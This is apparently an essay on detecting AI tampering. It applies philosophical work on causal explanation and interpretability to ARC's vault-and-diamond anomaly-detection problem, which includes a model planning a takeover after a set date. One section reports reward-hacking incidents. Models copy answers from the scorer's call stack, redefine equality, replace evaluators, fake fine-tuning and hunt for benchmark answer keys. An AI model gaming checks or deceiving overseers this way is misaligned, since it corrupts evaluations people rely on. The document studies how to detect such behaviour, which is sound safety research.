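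Lyons gives a similar but more exact answer. The relevant type is the complete algorithm together with the values of its parameters. Parameters here are general variables, such as lighting or attention, that systematically affect the processing. Of all the answers, this one applies most directly to trained models, because a trained model runs a computation that researchers can in principle examine in full. Day 40 and day 50 also count as different types if we treat the date as a parameter because it changes how the model handles every request.

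But it also flags the adder. Lyons notes that the number of digits affects how long people take to multiply by the school method, which makes that number a parameter. The same is true of adding in columns, so a sum with more digits than any in training would count as a new type. We might keep only the parameters that affect whether the readings are accurate, but the trusted set gives no evidence about which ones do, because its readings are always accurate.

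Olsson looks instead at how people classify things in practice. Most people who see a kitchen chair call it a chair, not furniture or a kitchen chair. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues documented this preference for a middle level in the 1970s. In one of their studies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, at least 530 of 540 answers used the same middle-level word. Olsson predicts similar agreement about beliefs, so most people would say Smith simply saw a tree. Martin Jönsson later showed people film clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers did tend to choose the same verbs to describe how the characters did so.

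People might agree just as readily that the system "stopped a robber", whatever the drill, which would spare the owner some false alarms. But the day-50 model is naturally described as checking the date and following its plan, and that description also covers the takeover. People also lack everyday words for most of what happens inside a predictor.

Olsson discusses a case in which added detail keeps reversing the verdict on whether a process is reliable. John recognises Susan by sight, which is reliable. The process counts as unreliable once we add that something partly blocks his view, and as reliable again once we add that the obstacle hides her body but not her face. Olsson's rule is to take the verdict from the most specific category under discussion, then assign the broadest category with the same verdict. This rule cannot work for an alarm based on novelty, because a case that is new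 at one level stays new however much detail we add. Taking the verdict from the most specific category would therefore produce the most false alarms.

Mark Heller thought it unreasonable to demand a fixed rule, because context makes clear which type of process a speaker means by "reliable". *Reliabilism and Relativism* defends a later version of this idea. Conee and Feldman agree that context is enough when a man lists three ways to start his old car (rolling it downhill, jump-starting it, and praying before turning the key) and then calls the one he has just used reliable. But when somebody remarks that Smith knows there is a maple outside, usually nothing in the conversation picks out a type of process. The speaker can also have the wrong process in mind. For example, Jones may think that Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse in bad light, when in fact she recognised its song.

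Context helps the owner of the vault more than it helps Jones, because the owner has the definite purpose of learning whether the diamond is there. That purpose gives the owner a reason to ignore the make of the drill. But the birdsong objection still applies. The owner may be thinking about walls and cameras while the system does something the owner has never imagined, and no context will supply a type for that.

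Two further replies are meant to show that other theories share the problem. Juan Comesaña points out that every theory of justified belief, including the one that Conee and Feldman favour, has to explain when a belief is based on certain evidence. He argues that this raises the same problem or one very like it, so reliabilists may use the notion of basing as freely as their critics do. The reply may be fair in a debate between theories, but it doesn't help the owner, because if we could take for granted that a forecast was based on the diamond, we wouldn't need a detector.

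In *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, Bishop (2009) argues that the problem affects all plausible theories of justification. Sandra, a doctor, judges that a heart patient is at low risk using a short decision tree that she knows to be more reliable than doctors' own judgment. Paula spends an afternoon doing a few thousand simple sums, then forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future in the last five minutes before five o'clock. She defends those beliefs as products of a very reliable process, the one behind her beliefs "between noon and five". Sandra's belief is justified and Paula's are not, yet both appeal to a type of process with an excellent record. Anyone who accepts Sandra's appeal and rejects Paula's needs a way to tell good types from contrived ones, whether or not they are reliabilists. In *The specificity of the generality problem*, Conee replies that Bishop's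 examples pose no such problem for some theories.

If Bishop is right, the difficulty in the vault is not unique to ARC's proposal. But his argument does not settle which level of detail to use, and anyone who wants to excuse tampering can use Paula's trick. A single looped feed hardly affects the record of "everything the system has done since we installed it".

Alvin Goldman, who founded modern process reliabilism, draws a more hopeful lesson from how common the problem is. Someone who watches Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots can rightly call her technique reliable without being able to specify it. But the watcher can see whether each shot goes in, while the owner of the vault sees only the readings and not whether they are correct.

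Speaking of "the mechanism" instead of a type of process does not help. Conee and Feldman mention a visual judgment that uses only black-and-white discrimination. They ask whether the mechanism behind it is the whole visual system, the part sensitive to black and white, or only the portion of that part that was active.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza face a similar difficulty in their theory of moral responsibility. As *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* (2012) explains, they hold that a person can be responsible without being able to act differently, but only if the mechanism that led to the action responds suitably to the person's reasons. To test this, we imagine giving the person a strong reason to act otherwise and consider what the same kind of mechanism would then do. Suppose a thief would have stopped if he had seen a policeman. If the mechanism is ordinary deliberation,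 it responds to reasons. If it is deliberation with no policeman in sight, adding a policeman replaces it with a different mechanism, and we learn nothing about the original. Fischer and Ravizza need to know whether the policeman's absence is part of the mechanism or only part of the circumstances, and Xu needs to know the same about the fact that it is before day 50.

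## Rules proposed for choosing the level of detail

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several rules for how much detail a causal explanation should include. They developed these rules for other problems, such as how thoughts can cause actions or which algorithm a neural network runs, but we can try each one on the vault. Suppose the camera shows a diamond on three nights. On Monday the diamond is on its pedestal. On Tuesday a robber has taken it and left a glass fake. On Wednesday the pedestal is empty and a recording plays on a loop. The owner needs a rule that separates the real diamond from the fake and the loop, but still groups together all the nights when the real diamond is there.

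### Proportional causes

In 1992 the philosopher Stephen Yablo described a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. When she pecks at a scarlet tile, it seems better to say that she pecked because it was red than because it was scarlet, since she would also have pecked at crimson. It seems wrong to say that she pecked because the tile was coloured, since she ignores blue. Yablo called a cause proportional if it is neither too specific nor too general for its effect. Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, gives a simple version of the rule, in which a proportional cause is enough to bring about the effect in the circumstances and nothing more general would be enough.

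On Monday, this rule at first seems to pick "a diamond". "A four-carat diamond turned slightly to the left" is too specific, and "an object on the pedestal" is too general, because a brick would not produce the picture. But a glass fake would, so "a diamond or a glass fake" is more general and still enough to explain the picture. Adding the looped recording makes the explanation more general again. If we keep going, we end up with a list, joined by "or", of everything that could have put a picture of a diamond on the screen. Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday then have the same explanation, and no alarm sounds.

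Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, gives Laura Franklin-Hall's version, in which the pigeon also pecks if someone feeds her, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum. The most general sufficient cause of her pecking is then the disjunction "a red target or food or a tickle or a shock".

Other ways of stating the rule don't avoid the problem. Yablo compared causes in pairs. On his rule, a general cause makes a specific one redundant if the effect would still have happened with the general cause but without the specific one. If the pedestal had held something that sparkled like a diamond but wasn't one, the camera would have shown the same picture, so "something that sparkles like a diamond" makes "a diamond" redundant. This time the preferred description doesn't contain an "or". Christian List and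 Peter Menzies instead require cause and effect to occur together across all the relevant situations. If those situations are the trusted set, both "a diamond" and "a diamond or a fake" pass, because the trusted set contains no fakes. If the relevant situations include nights like Tuesday, "a diamond" fails and "a diamond or a fake" passes.

List and Menzies's version also allows irrelevant details that are constant. The survey's example is "a red target together with the existence of black holes", which accompanies pecking as reliably as a red target does. In the trusted set of Filan's day-50 model, "a diamond, and a date before day 50" is as perfectly reliable as "a diamond". Rubenstein's version does better here because it depends on whether the diamond would be enough without the early date. But we would have to run the model with a later date to find out, and that experiment would reveal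 the takeover without any theory of explanation.

Yablo later suggested balancing generality against naturalness, the degree to which a description follows real divisions in nature. Diamond is a single chemical substance and "diamond or glass" is not, so his rule gives the owner the right answer on Tuesday, though perhaps for the wrong reason. In the survey's imagined example, a pigeon pecks at red things and at yellow things, and all and only these things turn out to reflect a particular kind of photon. That would make "red or yellow" a more natural category but not a better explanation of the pecking, because the pigeon's eye does not detect the kind of photon. A camera does not detect carbon either, so the chemistry of diamonds is a poor guide to why the picture appears.

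James Woodward applies proportionality less strictly. Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober had pointed out that a formula might give Y = 6 both when X = 3 and when X = 22. On a strict reading of the rule, it would then be false that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6. In The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward agrees that this is implausible. He instead checks whether a causal claim states a dependence that does not exist and, separately, whether it omits one that does. Omission is a matter of degree, so a claim can be less than fully proportional and still be true.

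Suppose we say that a diamond on the pedestal produces the picture, a fake produces it too, and an empty pedestal does not. This describes how the picture depends on the pedestal with neither fault, and it distinguishes the diamond from the fake. Woodward's earlier version would have penalised it because different causes have the same effect. Without that penalty, nothing limits the detail, and the explanation that omits least gives the exact physical state of everything involved. According to the survey, Woodward answers that nobody can ever supply such an explanation, so the best ones we can actually give are always at a higher level. That is a fair reply about pigeons, but developers can record every weight and activation in a predictor. They can therefore give the finest description, and at that level every night has its own explanation.

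Woodward also advises treating causes as separate variables, rather than lumping them together, if they work through distinct pathways and we can manipulate each one independently. By this standard the looped feed is separate from the real diamond, because the recording enters the system through the cable and we can switch it on whether or not there is a stone on the pedestal. The fake is not clearly separate, because its light takes the same path to the lens and it occupies the diamond's place. To separate the two we would have to say when one pathway ends and another begins, and according to the survey, Woodward's proposal still needs a precise criterion for that.

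### Difference-makers and cohesion

Michael Strevens tried to rule out the "or" directly in his book *Depth* (2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes his procedure. We start with a detailed physical account of how an event came about, written as premises from which the event follows. We then remove every premise we can and weaken the others as far as possible, provided that the event still follows and the derivation still tracks the causal process. The remaining premises describe the difference-makers. If a rock broke a window, for example, we would remove the rock's colour and replace its exact mass with something like "heavy enough".

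A sonic boom can also break a window, so the premise "a rock hit the window or a sonic boom reached it" would be weaker still. Strevens excludes this premise by requiring the model to be cohesive, meaning that the processes it covers must be close together in the space of possibilities that fundamental physics provides. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Depth*, the best model has the best combination of generality, cohesion and accuracy.

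*Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth* (Hall 2012) gives a good argument that we must measure cohesion over whole processes, not only over their beginnings. Someone launches a projectile in two slightly different ways. In one case it hits the window and breaks it. In the other it misses, but it breaks the sound barrier and the boom shatters the glass. The launches are neighbours, but the processes that break the window are very different. The same can happen in the vault when two action sequences differ by a single command and that command switches the screen from live to recorded footage.

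If we compare whole processes, the loop is easy to separate from the real diamond, because on Monday light travels from a stone to a lens and on Wednesday a computer reads a stored file. The fake is harder to separate. If the process starts with the stone on the pedestal, Monday and Tuesday differ only in the stone, and the light takes nearly the same course. We can even imagine a series of materials from glass to diamond, each bending light slightly more than the last. If the process starts earlier, it includes the robber's swap, which is very different from a quiet night. But a battle between two swarms of nanobots is also very different from a quiet night, so the earlier starting point catches the fake but also raises a false alarm about an honest defence.

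Rubenstein describes how one might measure cohesion. Causes vary along dimensions such as colour or loudness, and a set of causes is cohesive if it forms a connected region, roughly one that does not fall into separate pieces. Red is a connected region of the space of colours, but "red or green" covers two separate regions. On a scale with separate steps, such as a political spectrum that starts with far left, centre left and centre, "far left or centre left" is cohesive, but "far left or centre" is not because it skips centre left.

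Connectedness is too easy to achieve in the vault. Suppose the screen shows a mixture of recorded and live footage:

screen = w × recording + (1 − w) × live picture

With the diamond in place, we can raise w gradually from 0 to 1, and the screen shows a diamond the whole time. Once w is 1, we can carry the diamond out of the room, and the screen still shows it. These steps form a continuous path from a normal night to a theft, and every point on the path gives a good reading. So by this measure, the normal night and the theft belong to one cohesive set.

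A stricter measure, which Rubenstein also mentions, requires a set to include everything that lies between any two of its members. Halfway along the straight route, w is 0.5 and the diamond is halfway out of the room, so the picture shows only a faint diamond, and the theft counts as separate. But this measure can also separate two honest nights, for example if a camera sees the diamond directly on one night and in a mirror on the next, and shows a blank wall at every angle in between.

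All of this presupposes a space in which to measure distance. Strevens looks to fundamental physics to supply one, an approach Hall calls "hopelessly optimistic". The Stanford Encyclopedia also doubts that physics gives an objective basis for Strevens's judgments. He counts aircraft wings of different materials and stiffness as neighbours. But he seems to need a different verdict when two people throw similar rocks along similar paths and one rock breaks a bottle just before the other arrives. If those two processes were neighbours, the throw of the second rock to arrive would count as a cause of the breakage.

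Physics may also separate cases that belong together. Biologists use the Lotka–Volterra equations for the numbers of predators and prey, whether the animals are lions and zebras or spiders and flies. The physical processes are very different, but the philosopher Angela Potochnik points out that biologists seem quite content with the shared explanation. Strevens answers that they take some of the mechanism for granted and explain only the rest, which makes the explanation acceptable but shallow. For the vault, we could likewise take for granted whatever kept the diamond safe, as Xu proposed, and explain only how it came to appear on camera. But this changes which fact we are explaining, and the distance between a diamond and a fake remains as uncertain as before.

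Hall and Rubenstein propose other sources for the space. Rubenstein thinks that two properties are similar if they play similar parts in the laws of the relevant science, as red and orange do in their effects on light and on visual systems. Hall suggests using whichever classification of processes best organises our causal knowledge in a given field. Under either proposal, a diamond and a good fake are close together in optics but far apart in mineralogy, where hardness and heat conduction matter. To get the right answer about Tuesday, the owner must already have decided that mineralogy supplies the space, and that decision largely determines the level of detail, which cohesion was supposed to determine.

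### Differences that matter to the function

A debate about minds and brains produced a rule based on functions instead of distances. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that a human and an octopus could both be in pain even though their brains are very different, so pain could not be a kind of brain state. William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale replied in 1999 that Putnam used two levels of detail, describing pain coarsely enough for the two animals to share it but their brains finely enough for them to differ. Neuroscientists who compare brain areas across species describe brains more coarsely, and at that level many of the areas match.

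Shapiro proposed a way to tell which differences count, using corkscrews as his example. A waiter's corkscrew lifts the cork with a single lever, while a winged corkscrew has two arms that turn small gears, so they remove corks in different ways. A steel waiter's corkscrew and an aluminium one work the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how the lever lifts the cork. In 2016 Shapiro and Thomas Polger developed this into a fuller account in *The Multiple Realization Book*. On their account, two devices perform a function in different ways only if they differ in the features that make them perform it, and this difference goes beyond the ordinary variation among devices of one kind.

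If the function is to put a diamond on the screen, this rule gives the right answer about Wednesday. A stone that reflects light and a file that a computer plays back differ in exactly the features that produce the picture, so the loop is a new mechanism. The make of the robber's drill is irrelevant, so a different drill doesn't cause a false alarm. But the rule gives the wrong answer about Tuesday. The diamond and the glass fake both produce the picture by reflecting light in the same pattern. Whether the stone is carbon or glass is therefore as irrelevant as whether a part is steel or aluminium, and the rule implies that the two nights have one mechanism.

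We could choose a more demanding function, such as making the picture depend on whether the diamond is there. After the swap, taking the diamond away or bringing it back to the robber's house makes no difference to the picture, so the system no longer performs that function. This catches the fake, but only because we changed the fact being explained, not because of the rule about relevant differences.

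Even when the function is fixed, the right level of detail can still be unclear. Carl Gillett objected to Shapiro in 2003 that steel and aluminium have different atomic structures, which make the levers rigid in different ways. If "how it lifts the cork" includes how the lever stays rigid, the two metals do differ in a relevant feature. Shapiro can answer that only rigidity matters to lifting a cork, but this means stopping the explanation at rigidity, and the rule was supposed to determine where to stop.

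### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is the most exact of the proposals, and researchers can apply it to a trained network. Under it, a coarse causal model is correct if a change to the model has the same result as the matching change to the detailed system. Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern gave the definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Atticus Geiger and colleagues propose it as the theoretical foundation of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which understandable algorithms a neural network runs.

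The definition of abstraction uses a map, τ, that translates each state of the detailed system into a state of the coarse model. Every coarse state must be the translation of at least one detailed state. An intervention forces part of a system to take a chosen value. We intervene on the detailed system, let it run and translate the result. We also translate the intervention, apply it to the coarse model and let that run. If the two results always agree, the coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed system.

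For example, a toy predictor records what is on the pedestal, then computes two numbers, u and v, for how much diamond-like light reaches the left and right halves of the lens. If u + v is greater than 1, it predicts that the camera will show a diamond.

| On the pedestal | u | v | u + v | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.7 | Diamond on camera |
| Glass fake | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Diamond on camera |
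| Nothing | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | No diamond on camera |

One coarse model has a single switch for "enough light", which is on if u + v is greater than 1, and it forecasts a diamond if the switch is on. This model agrees with the predictor whatever values we force on u and v. Another model has two switches, one for u above 0.5 and one for v above 0.5, and it forecasts a diamond only if both are on. It gets every row of the table right, so only an intervention reveals that the predictor works differently. If we force u to 0.9 and v to 0.3, the predictor forecasts a diamond because the sum is 1.2, but the two-switch model does not.

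Here are three ways to describe the pedestal. The first distinguishes a diamond, a fake and nothing. The second distinguishes only a sparkling stone from nothing. Both match the predictor under every intervention, so both are correct, although they differ on whether Monday and Tuesday have the same explanation. The third distinguishes a diamond from no diamond, which is what the owner cares about. It fails because "no diamond" covers both the fake and the empty pedestal, which lead to opposite forecasts.

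In a trusted set without fakes, the coarse models "diamond or no diamond" and "sparkling stone or nothing" would both pass. A fake makes the first model fail, which seems to be the alarm the owner wants, but the second still passes. Christiano's suggestion of raising the alarm if any adequate explanation fails would catch the fake here. It would also raise an alarm over a new drill if one of the adequate models covered only old drills.

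### Counting the explanations of a small network

Causal abstraction allows several correct models even for the toy predictor. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted how many explanations fit a trained network under a fixed behaviour and standard of correctness. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list all its circuits, the parts that connect inputs to output.

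They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in 535.8 ways that were consistent with the neurons' activity, not counting those that only swapped the labels 0 and 1. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched the network for places where interventions on the algorithm and on the network always agreed. Both algorithms fitted, in 159 ways altogether. In total, the network had 45,702 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

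As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of algorithm placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate.

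The owner of the vault need not worry about all 45,702 explanations. The total counts one algorithm in two places as two explanations, and it may not matter to the owner which neurons run it. XOR also has only four input cases, apart from the noise added in training, so an explanation has little behaviour to fit. When networks learned several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, although the fall was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates. A predictor that has to forecast whole scenes might allow fewer explanations. But some of the XOR explanations are different algorithms, and two algorithms that agree on every trusted case can disagree on a new one. If several different algorithms like these are all correct statements of the normal reason, whether the alarm goes off may depend on which one we find first.

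### What happens if any map is allowed

Researchers also have to choose the map τ. They rarely expect each coarse variable to have its own neurons, so they transform the network's internal state and look for the variables in the result. To test a match, they run the network on one input, replace part of its transformed state with the corresponding part from another input, and see whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of correct predictions is called the interchange intervention accuracy. Most researchers allow only linear transformations, roughly rotations of the activation space, because they assume that networks store information linearly.

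Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the test is trivial. If any reversible transformation is allowed within a layer, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof covers the kind of intervention researchers use in practice, which replaces internal values with values from runs on other inputs. It assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, that for each layer and each output some state of the layer can produce that output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. A layer that still identifies the input contains, in some form, everything an algorithm could compute from that input. A complicated enough map can extract this information and choose internal states that lead to the desired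 output.

The proof shows only that such maps exist, and finding one from limited data might have been impossible, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. In their first task, a network took four short lists of numbers and decided whether the first two were equal, whether the last two were equal, and whether those two answers agreed. With linear maps, two natural algorithms were much harder to find in the network's third layer, which suggested that the relevant information had been transformed by then. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. Even in an untrained network with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80 per cent accuracy. A third algorithm stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, which Sutter and colleagues attributed to the maps' limited capacity.

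The second task used Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In each sentence, one of two people gives something away, and the model has to name the other. Only the two larger models tested learned to do this. Yet a non-linear map matched the algorithm to randomly initialised models of every size with 100 per cent accuracy. This accuracy was measured on examples held out of the map's training, so the map had not simply memorised its answers.

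These results make unrestricted maps hard to use for counting explanations. An owner who used them could find a match for the honest route from diamond to light to picture in a predictor that had never learned to represent diamonds. Rubenstein coins "gred" for "red or green" to show that any disjunction can have a one-word name. A complicated map similarly gives a single coarse value to internal states of a network that have nothing else in common. τ can therefore reintroduce the disjunction that made proportionality useless as an alarm.

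In the largest Pythia model, simpler maps became enough for a match as training went on, and linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained. The complexity of the map needed is therefore some evidence of whether the model really runs the algorithm. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and researchers who used simpler probes to read information out of networks argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it.

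The owner could decide in advance to use only linear maps, which would exclude the most contrived translations. This assumes that the predictor stores the relevant information linearly, but there is evidence that networks store some concepts non-linearly. If "the diamond is on the pedestal" is one of those concepts, a linear map may miss the normal mechanism and cause a false alarm.

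## Tampering that uses parts of the normal mechanism

Suppose the vault's owner has decided which fact to explain and in how much detail. Tampering may still use most of the mechanism that operates on a normal night, because a robber needs some of the owner's equipment to fool the owner. Even a looped feed needs a working screen. The five cases below are ordered roughly by how much of the normal mechanism they keep.

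| Case | What stays the same | What changes | Step that becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looped camera feed | Cable and screen | The signal comes from a file | Tonight's light from the pedestal produced the picture |
| Fake diamond | Light, lens, cable and screen | The stone | The same arrangement of atoms lasted from one frame to the next |
| Atom-for-atom replica | All of these, and the arrangement of atoms | How the arrangement came to be there | It lasted because small disturbances could not break it |
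| Copied reference answer | The checker, its answer and the comparison | Where the submitted answer comes from | The program worked the answer out from the input |
| Deceptive model | The whole network, including its knowledge of the world | What makes its answers vary | The answers vary with what the model believes |

The order is rough because there is no common unit for parts of a vault and parts of a neural network.

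### From the looped feed to the replica

The loop enters the normal causal chain at the cable, while the fake enters it earlier, at the pedestal. The earlier the tampering enters the chain, the more of the normal explanation stays true.

The replica keeps even the arrangement of atoms, but ARC still counts the reason the arrangement lasts as new. Normally it lasts because each atom sits in a potential well, a dip in energy that ordinary warmth and vibration can't knock it out of. In the replica, the arrangement survived an enormous disturbance by design.

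This answer has odd results. Suppose the owner's jeweller takes the real diamond out between two frames, cleans it and puts it back exactly as it was. This is also an enormous disturbance planned to end where it began, so the normal reason fails even though the diamond is the original. And once a replica is on the pedestal, its atoms resist small disturbances just as any other diamond's do. The normal reason fails only during the swap, and the next night's footage has an entirely normal explanation. Christiano adds that the meaning of "stealing" isn't what he ultimately cares about, but the same problem would arise for a perfect copy of a person, where it would matter much more.

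### Copying the checker's answer

A coding agent can defeat its checker without altering it. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes an example. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program for a graphics processor. The scoring script computed the correct answer and compared it with the output of o3's program. But o3's program searched the call stack, the record of the functions a computer is currently running, found the scorer's answer there and returned it. The checker correctly reported that the two answers matched. The normal explanation fails one step earlier, because the program didn't work out its answer from the input.

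The program that copied the answer also switched off the synchronisation that the scorer needed to measure running time. Switching it off interfered with a measuring instrument, but copying the answer did not. If tampering requires such interference, then copying the answer is not tampering, and neither is putting a fake diamond in front of a working camera. The change-of-reason definition counts all three as tampering.

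In two other cases from METR, o3 tampered with the checker instead. It redefined equality so that every comparison returned true, and it replaced an evaluator with a function that always reported success. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for this sort of cheating, allows both approaches. Agents can write a program that reads the expected outputs from a file of test cases and returns them, or they can edit the test files to match what their program already outputs.

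An earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, came close to building a replica. It was asked to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains it a little further) without changing what the script does. According to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, the model failed a few times and then wrote a script that copied the reference model and added random noise to the weights. The result looked like a fine-tuned model but had not been fine-tuned.

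The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has found similar cases in its own tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman distinguish solution contamination, where a model finds information that reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring. In one of CAISI's examples of contamination, GPT-5 looked up published solutions to hacking puzzles and submitted the secret strings it found in them. In another, agents found such a string that had been left in a configuration file by accident. In a third, o3 had to fix an old bug in an open-source library and read a newer version that already contained the fix.

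If the copied fix works, the bug is gone. That is enough for a user who only wanted working software, and programmers often copy known fixes. But the evaluators wanted to know whether the model could find the fix itself, and for that purpose the tests passed for the wrong reason. CAISI's *Background* treats a result as invalid if it violates the evaluator's intent, whatever the model understood about the rules. So the same test can pass for the normal reason as a measurement of the software and for a new reason as a measurement of the model.

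Agents have since gone to greater lengths to copy answers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking and looked for the answer key online. Anthropic found two runs in which the model located and decoded the key and sixteen in which it tried and failed. When the software company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on a set of programming tasks, the reviewer judged that Opus had retrieved 63 per cent of its successful solutions rather than deriving them. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that every model the institute checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. Common methods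 included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software to see if it would leak them.

How evaluators classify such successes can greatly change their results. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which in one task extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR summarises a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Counting Sol's cheating as failure gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, and counting it as success gives more than 270 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gives 71 hours, with an uncertainty range from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

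### The same parts, varying for different reasons

In ARC's example of the paperclip-loving video predictor, no part of the deceptive model has been replaced. The network that answered honestly in training later lies, using the same knowledge of the world. ARC looks for the difference in the sources of variation, meaning whatever makes the output go up or down from one case to the next.

A toy model shows how this could work. Let the output be y = b + s, where b is the model's belief about the diamond (1 for safe, 0 for gone) and s is an adjustment it makes for strategic reasons. In the trusted set, b is 1 half the time and s is always 0, so the average output is 0.5. On a new night the diamond is gone, so b is 0, but the model adds s = 1. The output is 1, just as on an honest night with the diamond in place. Both outputs are 0.5 above the average:

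honest night: (1 − 0.5) + (0 − 0) = 0.5

deceptive night: (0 − 0.5) + (1 − 0) = 0.5

The belief accounts for the whole difference on the honest night. On the deceptive night, it lowers the output, and the good forecast comes from s, which never varied in the trusted set.

We can divide the credit easily in this model because b and s are added. A real network may combine them in ways that don't let us divide the credit, so ARC proposes leaving out parts of the explanation instead of parts of the network. The method also depends on s having stayed constant, and a few unnoticed lies in training would prevent that.

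Christiano hopes the same approach would work on a predictor that isn't lying. Suppose the predictor suspects that it is in a simulation created to influence predictors like it. Its forecasts are usually ordinary, but at a key moment it concludes that the simulators are likely to introduce an error, so it forecasts that error. It uses the same parts as before and still reports what it expects, but its answer now depends on a belief about the simulators. A test that counted only deception as a new reason would miss this case.

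### Repairs and better-rested inspectors

An honest change can replace more of the mechanism than a theft does. Suppose a camera breaks and the owner installs one with a different lens, sensor and software. The repair changes almost every part between the pedestal and the screen, whereas the robber with the glass fake changed only the stone. A detector that counted shared parts would therefore rate the repair as more anomalous than the theft.

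Filan's objection involves a similar case, in which an AI keeps the human inspectors healthy and alert. Filan thought the verdict might depend on how far back the explanation goes. We could stop at the fact that people keep the sensors working and chose the upgrades themselves, but we would then miss the tampering if an AI had talked them into an upgrade that hides a theft.

Xu replied that the sensors could be changed slowly, with a new trusted set supplied each time, although he mostly considered the problem outside the current scope of the work. This might work in practice, but it doesn't explain why a repaired camera is harmless and a looped one is not. One difference is how closely the reading depends on the outcome. Suppose tired inspectors notice 80 of every 100 missing diamonds and rested inspectors notice 95. Rest changes the mechanism, but it makes the inspectors' reports depend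 more closely on whether the diamond is there. A looped feed doesn't depend on the diamond at all.

### The right effect by the wrong route

Philosophers call a causal chain deviant when a cause has its usual effect, but by a route that seems to disqualify it. H. P. Grice discussed perception in this way in 1961, and Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (2017) quote some of his cases in *Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception*. Suppose somebody stimulates a man's brain so that he seems to see a clock on a shelf, and a clock happens to be there. If we take the clock away, his impression stays the same. Grice thought we would deny that he saw the clock, because it played no part in producing the impression. In another case, someone seems to see a pillar, and there is a pillar just where it appears to be, but a mirror in front of it reflects a different pillar.

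We can build both cases in the vault. As in the clock case, a looped feed may show a diamond while the real one is still on its pedestal, so the reading is true, but for a new reason. In the other case, a mirror hides the pedestal and shows the camera a diamond in the next room. The lens works and the light comes from a real diamond, but not the one the camera is supposed to monitor.

Donald Davidson found the same problem in intentional action. *On deviant causal chains* (2009) quotes his example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally.

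In one of CAISI's tests, agents had to exploit a known flaw in a server's software, and in one task they could prove success by making the server unresponsive. GPT-4o kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding. The scoring system correctly recorded that the server was down, but the flaw hadn't caused this. The case resembles the climber's only in that the final result doesn't show how it came about, since the agent chose its method and the climber didn't.

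One of the earlier rules, Yablo's requirement that a cause be proportional to its effect, would not reliably exclude a robber's route of this kind. McDonnell argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that three well-known deviant chains all violate this requirement. If so, proportionality would give action, perception and knowledge a common test. But in the vault, "a diamond or a fake" can pass that test better than "a diamond" as the cause of the picture.

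### Artificial eyes and the censor

Grice and others proposed that seeing requires the standard causal process, in which light from the scene reaches the eye and a signal travels along the optic nerve to the brain. Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, rejects this because it excludes too much. Some people's visual systems might work on different principles from everyone else's, and we would still say they could see. Lewis also holds that a blind person would see if they used an artificial eye made of a small television camera, a computer and electrodes in the brain, although hardly any of the standard process would remain. He objects to widening "the standard process" to include such cases, because we could do so only by already knowing which processes allow someone to see.

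He also rejects judging a process by how often it works. An artificial eye with a loose wire may give nonsense most of the time, but the wearer sees while the wire touches its contact. And a long run of hallucinations that happen to be accurate would still be hallucinations. If this is right, an owner can't use a mechanism's rarity or its long record to settle whether a reading is genuine.

Lewis's own test is whether experience depends on the scene across a range of alternatives. Every scene in some large class of possible scenes would have to cause an experience that closely matches it. The class must also divide into many groups, so that scenes from different groups would cause different experiences. Without this second condition, an experience of blackness in pitch darkness would pass, because it matches every dark scene equally well.

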